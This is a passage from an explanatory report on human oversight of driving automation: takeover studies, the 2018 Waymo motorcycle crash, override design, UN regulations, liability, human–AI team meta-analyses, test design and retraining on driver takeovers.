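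The right display therefore depends on the failure. A missing box can reveal that the system hasn't detected a pedestrian. An uncertainty display can draw attention to a pedestrian the system has detected but whose movements it can't predict. When the system has detected a truck but makes a confident, wrong forecast about it, the driver needs to see the forecast itself and disagree with it.

### Teaching drivers where the system fails

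Drivers can also learn to anticipate failures. Matsuo and colleagues tested this with 45 people in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h. The system could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog with visibility below 40 metres, and all participants read about these limits beforehand.

Everyone then drove through 13 practice scenes, eight of which triggered a takeover request. One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, as in "Sharp curve, take over!" A third heard the cause and then, once they had switched the automation back on, an explanation of the limit. In the last scene, the automation switched off without a takeover request as the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

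| What drivers heard | Median score on a test of the limits (of 13) | Collisions (of 15 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 7 |
| Request and cause | 12 | 6 |
| Request, cause and later explanation | 13 | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 drivers who heard explanations took over before the automation switched off, compared with four and five in the other two groups. Their reported workload was no higher. The explanation came after the emergency, when the driver had time to listen. This seems better than adding words to an urgent alarm.

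The result may not generalise far, though. The groups were small, all the drivers were aged 22 to 28, and none had to do another task while the car drove. The final curve also repeated a situation they had practised minutes earlier, and a road sign gave its curvature. Drivers can learn and look out for a limit such as "curves under 230 metres". It's harder to teach them when a predictor will misjudge a truck, particularly if its errors change each time engineers retrain it. The same method might work where a predictor leaves out a stable, visible cue, such as the ending lane that Honda's system didn't use.

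### The takeover that injured a motorcyclist

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. According to the collision report by Waymo (2018), a car in the lane to its left began to move over because a truck was blocking two lanes. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to move into the lane on the right. A motorcycle travelling behind at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to pass. The Waymo car's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

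Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) says that the driver did not see the motorcyclist move over. The driver correctly forecast what the car on the left would do but made the wrong manoeuvre in response. The motorcycle was gaining on the driver's car by 7 mph, or about 3 metres per second, and had only just changed lanes, so a glance at the right-hand lane a couple of seconds earlier could have shown it empty.

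Waymo claimed that its system would have avoided the crash. Waymo's John Krafcik, in a statement quoted by Digital Trends, said the system had correctly predicted what both the merging car and the motorcyclist would do. In Waymo's simulation, the system responded by slowing and moving slightly within its lane. *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) was sceptical, on the grounds that technology companies are reluctant to admit gaps in their hardware.

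A replay can establish only part of the claim. If the car stored its forecasts, engineers or an outside investigator with the log can look up what the system predicted at the moment of the takeover. They can also run the same software on the recorded sensor data to find out what it would have done next.

After that moment, the recording no longer matches the simulation, because the real car moved right while the simulated car slows in its lane. Someone therefore has to decide how the rider would have reacted. If the rider passes on the right as recorded, the simulated car avoids them. But if the rider is still directly behind when the car slows by another 3 metres per second, the motorcycle closes at about 6 metres per second instead of 3, and the outcome depends on how soon the rider brakes or swerves. The simulated driver on the left may also behave differently when the Waymo car makes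 room.

A single run therefore shows that the system could have avoided the crash under one set of assumptions. Many runs with different reactions would be better evidence, especially if Waymo published the share that ended in a collision. Waymo's claim is still plausible, since slowing in the lane didn't require the car to enter a space the motorcycle was about to occupy.

The choice of cases also matters. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes reconstructing the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulating the company's system in them. Waymo left out crashes in situations that its cars would not face in service at the time. Because it used every remaining crash, it could not pick only flattering ones. But it had to reconstruct many of the details, whereas the 2018 test car had recorded the scene with its own sensors.

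A fair judgement of overrides has to include the ones that ended well. Suppose, hypothetically, that drivers take over 1,000 times and cause one crash, and that replays suggest the machine would have crashed five times if left alone. The drivers prevented more crashes than they caused, but anyone who replayed only their crash would conclude that they should not have taken over.

The crash shows designers that a driver may be unable to tell what the system has forecast or how it plans to respond. If Waymo is right, the system had already forecast the hazard and had a response ready, so the driver's best choice was to leave it in control. But a test driver whose job is to take over when in doubt can't be expected to assume that.

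### Braking without switching the system off

The test driver in Mountain View took over all the driving to deal with one car. A partial override lets the driver change the speed or direction while the system handles the rest. In the conventional Level 2 design, pressing the brake switches the automation off, so a driver who wants a little more room behind a merging truck also loses steering assistance.

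Illgner and colleagues compared a system that switches off when the driver brakes with one that stays on. They also compared two ways of starting a manoeuvre such as entering a roundabout. In one, the driver had to confirm it with the accelerator or a button. In the other, the car went ahead if the road seemed clear and the driver had looked in the required directions. The 124 participants were BMW employees who did not develop automated functions, and each tried one combination.

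The main measure was how often people braked when it was advisable but not strictly necessary, such as when pedestrians stood beside a crosswalk. They braked 25.3% of the time when the system stayed on afterward and 16.5% when braking switched it off. Among drivers of the car that proceeded without explicit confirmation, the figures were 24.6% and 12.9%.

Illgner and colleagues conclude that this version benefits in particular, but the evidence is weak because the benefit did not differ significantly between the two versions. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply roughly 26% and 20% for drivers who had to confirm, a smaller difference in the same direction.

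More braking doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The pedestrians at the crosswalks never crossed, so in hindsight every stop or slowdown there was unnecessary. But braking lightly and early keeps more options open for the driver, and a design that switches everything off in response encourages drivers to delay braking.

One simple way to combine the two inputs is to apply whichever braking is stronger:

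braking applied = max(driver's braking, system's braking)

If the system is holding its speed and the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the car slows at 1 m/s². If a car ahead then stops suddenly and the system brakes at 6 m/s², the car slows at 6 m/s². The driver can brake harder than the system but can't accidentally cancel its emergency braking.

When the driver releases the brake, the system still gives the truck a 5% chance of cutting in, because nothing has changed its forecast. It therefore speeds up again, closing the gap the driver was trying to leave, and the driver may have to brake repeatedly. A better design would hold the lower speed until the truck has merged or dropped behind. It could also treat the braking as weak evidence of a hazard ahead and raise its forecast probabilities slightly, so that the driver could inform the system as well as override it by braking. The evidence would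 have to be weak because braking doesn't show which vehicle the driver is responding to, or why.

Partial control creates confusion about who is doing what. In the interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, drivers described switching the system off by accident with the steering wheel. One found it hard to show Tesla's Autopilot that their hands were on the wheel without disengaging it. A system that tolerates small inputs makes accidental disengagements less likely. But a driver who has braked may wonder whether the car is still steering, and the car could leave its lane if they guess wrong. The display should show separately who controls speed and who controls steering, and the car should make a sound when control of either switches between driver and car.

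### What the regulations say about driver input

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. It generally gives the driver priority. The driver can override the system by steering past a threshold meant to prevent accidental takeovers, or by braking harder than the system does.

As an exception, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision. In a situation like the one in Mountain View, a car with this function could resist the driver's steering and keep out of the motorcycle's way.

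The same exception could be dangerous when the driver is right. Suppose a driver swerves towards a parked car to avoid a child whom the sensors haven't detected. The system detects only the parked car, so it may classify the swerve as the cause of a collision and weaken it. The regulation permits suppression but doesn't require it. Designers who use suppression should limit it to obstacles whose positions the sensors have measured clearly, and should be very reluctant to suppress braking.

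Regulation 157 also normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins a manoeuvre to stop. This is well above Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds, but shorter than the time drivers may need to regain stable control. Because the ten seconds start with the request, they offer no protection when the system fails without issuing one.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. The driver remains responsible for the car and must be able to override the system. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and alert them after they look away for about five seconds. The test-track crashes show the limits of monitoring where drivers look, because those drivers were looking at the object they hit.

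The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The UN amends the regulations often, so designers working elsewhere should check the current texts. They should also check the UN's global regulation on automated driving systems, which was scheduled for a vote in June 2026.

### Who answers for the outcome

Under SAE International's levels, the driver must catch wrong forecasts up to Level 2 and the system must catch them from Level 3 upwards, although a Level 3 driver must still respond to takeover requests. The levels define engineering roles, and courts and legislatures decide liability separately. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in a similar way to Level 3. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable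 for how the car drives, but they become responsible again after a request to take over.

At Level 2 the driver is responsible for supervising the system, but the manufacturer can still be liable for a crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. After the Tempe crash, however, prosecutors charged the test driver and not Uber. A company that relies on people to override its system should expect a court to ask whether they had a realistic chance to do so.

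People who take control generally become responsible for what they do with it. The official form for the Mountain View crash lists the car as in "conventional mode" because the test driver had taken over before the impact. A count of crashes in self-driving mode would omit it, even though it began with a decision about whether to trust the machine's forecast.

A Level 3 driver who misses a silent failure was entitled to look away and received no takeover request, so blaming them would contradict the role the design gave them. A driver who overrides badly, by contrast, may have made things worse or may have been correcting an error that only the machine's records would reveal. Regulation 157 requires the car to record when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or suppresses the driver's input, but it doesn't require the car to store its forecasts. A record that meets the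 rule can therefore show who was in control, but not whether the machine had predicted the hazard.

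## Testing whether driver and machine forecast better together

To find out whether people improve a system's driving overall, a team has to compare the driver and machine working together against each working alone, because records of single crashes are not enough. The combination should beat the better of the two on scenes that weren't selected for the machine's failures. If it beats only the driver, the car would do better without the driver's input.

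### How people and AI do together on other tasks

On average, combinations of people and AI fail this test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

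| The combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually helped people, but where it was more accurate than they were, it did better alone. In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same set-up was used to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

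In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as a driver does when overriding a car. When a driver flags something instead, the machine decides after receiving the driver's forecast. The average loss therefore applies more directly to overriding than to informing. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

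An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth keeping, even if the AI is more accurate overall. That is a reasonable argument for keeping drivers involved, but a company that relies on it should have to count those errors.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 studies on their own showed no overall loss or gain. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, found the loss again. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Experiments that divided the task between person and AI had better results, though they may have differed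 in other ways too. AI agents did the review's searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants saw the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. Compared with the human or AI alone, whichever did better, the combination averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence is tentative because neither average is clearly different from zero and no study varied the feedback experimentally. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may persuade people to follow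 the AI, and without feedback people can't learn when following it is a mistake.

The machine's confidence also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When it separated them better, people working with the AI were more likely to be more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. A team choosing between two equally accurate predictors for a car should therefore prefer the one whose confidence better separates right forecasts from wrong ones.

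### A test with three arms

Neither of the main driving experiments meets the standard. Wang and colleagues tested Honda's prototype in scenarios chosen to challenge the system, and had nobody drive those scenarios manually. Kuribayashi and colleagues asked people only about pedestrians that the system treated as doubtful. A better test would start with a representative mix of scenes.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 merges are hard for the machine. Drivers' flags fix four of those ten, but false flags make the car slow unnecessarily in 2% of the other 990. A test on only the hard merges would show that flags fix 40% of failures. Across all 1,000 merges, they fix four failures and cause about 20 unnecessary slowdowns. That may still be worthwhile, but the designer needs both numbers to decide.

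Hard merges are rare, so a team can test extra ones and then weight the results to match their real share of merges. The team still needs to test plenty of ordinary merges, because those account for 99% of the weight. If 10 of 500 ordinary merges are falsely flagged, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3.7%, or roughly 10 to 36 unnecessary slowdowns per 1,000 merges.

The test then needs three arms: driver alone, machine alone, and both together. One set of recorded clips is enough to test forecasts in all three. The person answers before seeing the machine's forecast, the machine forecasts the same scene, and engineers combine the two with a formula they fixed beforehand. To test driving, people drive manually in one arm, ride without giving input in another, and ride with the flag or the question available in the third. The machine-alone arm should be run in a simulator or on a closed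 track, since a Level 2 car on a public road needs a driver to supervise it.

Drivers' flags may prevent hazards only by making the car slow more often, which a different threshold could also do. The team should therefore also test the machine alone, with its threshold set so that it slows as often as the combination does. If the machine alone then prevents as many hazards, the driver's forecasts have added no benefit.

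The combined forecasts should beat the driver's alone and the machine's alone in two separate comparisons. Using the higher of the two solo scores as the threshold makes the test slightly too hard, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. If the driver and machine were equally accurate, at about 90%, and each were scored on 106 trials, the higher score would overstate their true accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average.

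Researchers should count misses and false alarms separately in every arm of an experiment. In the Nagoya experiment, the touchscreen was slightly more accurate than the plain pedal only because it led to fewer needless stops. With either control, the car drove past just as many pedestrians who meant to cross.

The team should also measure what happens to the car behind. A simple measure is the braking its driver needs to avoid a collision if the car ahead holds its new speed:

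required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

A car closing at 8 m/s must brake at 2 m/s² if the gap is 16 metres and at 4 m/s² if it is 8 metres. Comparing this required braking across the three arms is fairer than comparing false flags alone, because a machine that misses a cut-in and brakes late also endangers the car behind. The simulated driver behind should sometimes be slow to react, as real drivers are.

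Measurements have to continue after an override, because a simulator that pauses when the driver first touches the controls can miss the most dangerous moment. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This doesn't mean that taking over made things worse, since the gap might have shrunk further without it.

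Finally, the test should follow drivers for weeks, because a good result from the first hour could reflect attention that won't last. The typical experiment in Berger and colleagues' analysis lasted one session, with about 30 trials and no practice. Drivers get far fewer chances to learn. If a decisive merge sign turns up once every 2.8 hours, someone who drives for an hour each working day sees about 11 in six weeks, and spends 30 hours getting used to a car that usually needs no help. The team should compare how many hazards drivers flag in the first and sixth weeks, and use a camera to record whether they are watching the road.

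### How many trials a small difference needs

The Nagoya counts also show how little a small experiment can settle. People responded correctly in 97 of 106 trials with the touchscreen (91.5%) and 96 of 107 with the pedal (89.7%), a gap of 1.8 percentage points. The standard error, which describes how much that gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

√(0.915 × 0.085 / 106 + 0.897 × 0.103 / 107) ≈ 0.040

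or 4 points. The results are therefore compatible with a touchscreen that is 6 points less accurate than the pedal or almost 10 points more accurate.

Suppose the true accuracies are 89% and 91%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials with each method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.89 × 0.11 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 0.02² ≈ 3,500

This calculation treats every trial as independent, but the Nagoya participants each completed about six trials per method, and someone who misjudges one pedestrian may well misjudge the next. If different people tested each method and each person's trials were correlated at 0.1, the team would need 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many trials, or about 5,300 trials from nearly 900 people per method. Having the same people try both methods, as in Nagoya, offsets part of this increase because each person's general skill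 affects both scores.

Recorded clips make the numbers more manageable. When engineers score the same clips with and without the person's answer, only the clips where the answer changes the forecast affect the comparison. If it corrects 3% of forecasts and spoils 1%, the gain is again 2 points, but the team needs only about

2.8² × (0.03 + 0.01) / 0.02² ≈ 780 clips

At a cut-in rate of 5%, though, only 39 of those clips would contain a cut-in, so estimating misses separately would require more clips.

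Small studies can still find large differences. With the button, people were right in 84 of 106 trials, 12 percentage points below the touchscreen, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. After correcting for the six possible pairs of methods, that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so there is good reason to suspect that people do worse with the button, but not proof. Continuous measures such as speed fluctuation can also reveal more than a count of right and wrong responses, and the touchscreen's smoother drive was statistically significant with only 18 people.

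A few trials can also show that a failure is possible. The touchscreen's four wrong clearances were enough to show that the car needs its own emergency braking, and interviews with 15 drivers revealed how confusing an ignored flag can be. A team can fix problems like these before paying for a test with thousands of trials.

### Replaying an override

Logs from real drives offer many more cases, but they contain only what happened after the driver took over. Engineers can use counterfactual replay to estimate what would have happened otherwise:

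1. Find the driver's first input. Among takeovers that involved braking or steering, Wang and Zhou found that drivers had begun before the assistance switched off in 65.6%.
2. Load the same version of the software, with the tracks and forecasts it had at that moment.
3. Let the software drive a simulated car, and generate the sensor data it would have received from each new position.
4. Move the other road users, either along their recorded paths or with a model of how they react.
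5. Count collisions, near misses and unnecessary stops, and compare them with what happened in the real drive.

Drivers often take over for reasons other than correcting the system, such as leaving the motorway. Wang and Zhou began with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and kept 6,206 after removing turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and cases with an unclear context. Replaying all the clips would have mixed routine takeovers with those prompted by the system's mistakes.

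Step 3 has become much more realistic. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns a recording into a moving three-dimensional scene. Its simulator can produce camera images and lidar data from places the real car never went. But the surrounding traffic still follows its recorded paths, no matter what the simulated car does.

Replaying recorded traffic can make an override look better than it was. Suppose the driver brakes for a truck whose lane is ending, and the truck moves into the gap. In a replay without the override, the machine keeps its speed, the truck moves over exactly as recorded, and the two collide. But the real truck driver might have waited if there had been no gap.

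Replaying a recorded drive can also make the machine look better. If the driver sped up to pass a truck, the truck driver may have stayed in the lane because there was no room. In the replay, the truck stays there even when the machine leaves a gap that a real truck driver would have moved into.

A model of how people react can reduce these errors, but only if its reactions are realistic. Small mistakes grow quickly. A vehicle that brakes 2 m/s² harder than the simulation assumes is 1 metre from its simulated position after one second and 25 metres after five, so short replays are more reliable. Wang and Zhou simulated just one second, and asked the reverse question of what a person would have done while the assistance was driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when the real car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated person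 would have been. This comparison helps identify driving that people don't accept, but it can't show whether a crash would have followed.

For longer replays, engineers can run each case with a range of reactions from other road users and report how much the result varies. Suppose that in 100 overrides, the machine avoids a crash under every reaction in 70 cases, crashes under every reaction in five, and crashes under only some reactions in the other 25. The overrides then prevented between five and 30 crashes, if the range includes what people would really have done. The 2018 motorcycle crash would probably be among the 25.

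### Retraining the machine on drivers' corrections

Engineers can use the same logs to improve the machine, but an override is hard to learn from. Suppose a driver brakes on a street where a bus is pulling out and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Engineers can't tell from the log which of them worried the driver. The system may even have forecast both correctly but chosen a poor plan. Or the driver may have braked to get a more comfortable gap, without expecting a crash.

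A log of takeovers omits the bad forecasts that drivers let pass. If the system makes 100 bad forecasts and drivers brake for 30, the other 70 look the same as good ones. A company can find some of these by also saving random stretches of ordinary driving and comparing the system's forecasts with what each vehicle did next.

An early attempt to learn from people asked them about forecasts directly instead of using overrides. In *HPTP*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) collected about 1,500 nuScenes scenes in which at least one of two predictors had failed badly. Annotators looked at ten forecast paths from each predictor and picked the set that was more varied while still following the rules of the road. Each choice took about 20 seconds, so the whole collection would take little more than eight hours. Rahimi and Alahi then trained a reward model, which scores forecasts by how likely people are to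 prefer them, and used this approach to retrain one of the predictors. The best version of the reward model predicted the annotators' choices 80% of the time.

The final error of the closest path fell from 9.28 to 8.63 metres on hard scenes but stayed at 1.68 metres on the full validation set. The improvement is weak evidence that human preferences helped. The hard scenes were those in which the original predictor's error exceeded 5 metres, so almost any change to the predictor might have lowered the average error there. The better reward models also received the distance between each forecast and the path the vehicle took, so retraining may have rewarded accuracy directly, with little help from the annotators. A comparison with a reward based only on that distance would have shown whether the preferences helped.

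Later methods learn from takeovers. In *TakeAD* (2025), an expert program runs alongside the driving model and takes over when certain conditions are met. The model learns both to imitate the expert and to prefer its choices. A program can intervene more consistently than a person, but it won't correct mistakes its conditions don't cover.

Ren and colleagues used 11,162 real takeovers from supervised cars in Chinese cities to train a driving model. Human drivers often intervene late or without need, so copying them can teach a car to respond late or to abandon a good manoeuvre. The researchers therefore created alternatives for the six seconds before each takeover. Some started the driver's correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier, and others were variations on the model's own plans. A separate model scored them, and an alternative replaced the recorded path as a training example only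 if its score was clearly higher, which happened for about a third of the examples.

They tested the results on reconstructed takeover scenes:

| Version | Success in all 587 scenes | Success in cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70.9% | 86.9% |
| Copying drivers' recorded paths | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Using the adjusted examples | 81.6% | 92.7% |

Adjusting the examples clearly worked better than copying them. Copying appeared to do harm in cut-ins, but that is much less certain because it led to about five more failures in roughly 245 scenes.

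These figures can't show how the retrained car behaves on an ordinary drive, since every scene came from a takeover. The success checks Ren and colleagues describe cover collisions and invalid output but not needless braking, and the other vehicles don't react to the car. They also retrained only the part of the model that plans the car's path and left its forecasts of other road users unchanged. Their method can therefore teach a car to leave more room for a truck without improving its forecast of what the truck will do.

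To improve the forecast, engineers need to know which road user the driver was responding to. A flag provides this because it identifies a vehicle and the manoeuvre the driver expects before the outcome is known. If the driver overrides the system, the car could ask at the end of the trip whether they braked for a particular vehicle, for comfort or for another reason. The answers would be imperfect, but even a few hundred would help engineers sort the rest of the log.

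Retraining can change which cues a predictor fails to use, so the team should repeat the three-arm test after each major update and remeasure the driver's likelihood ratio before giving a flag its previous weight.
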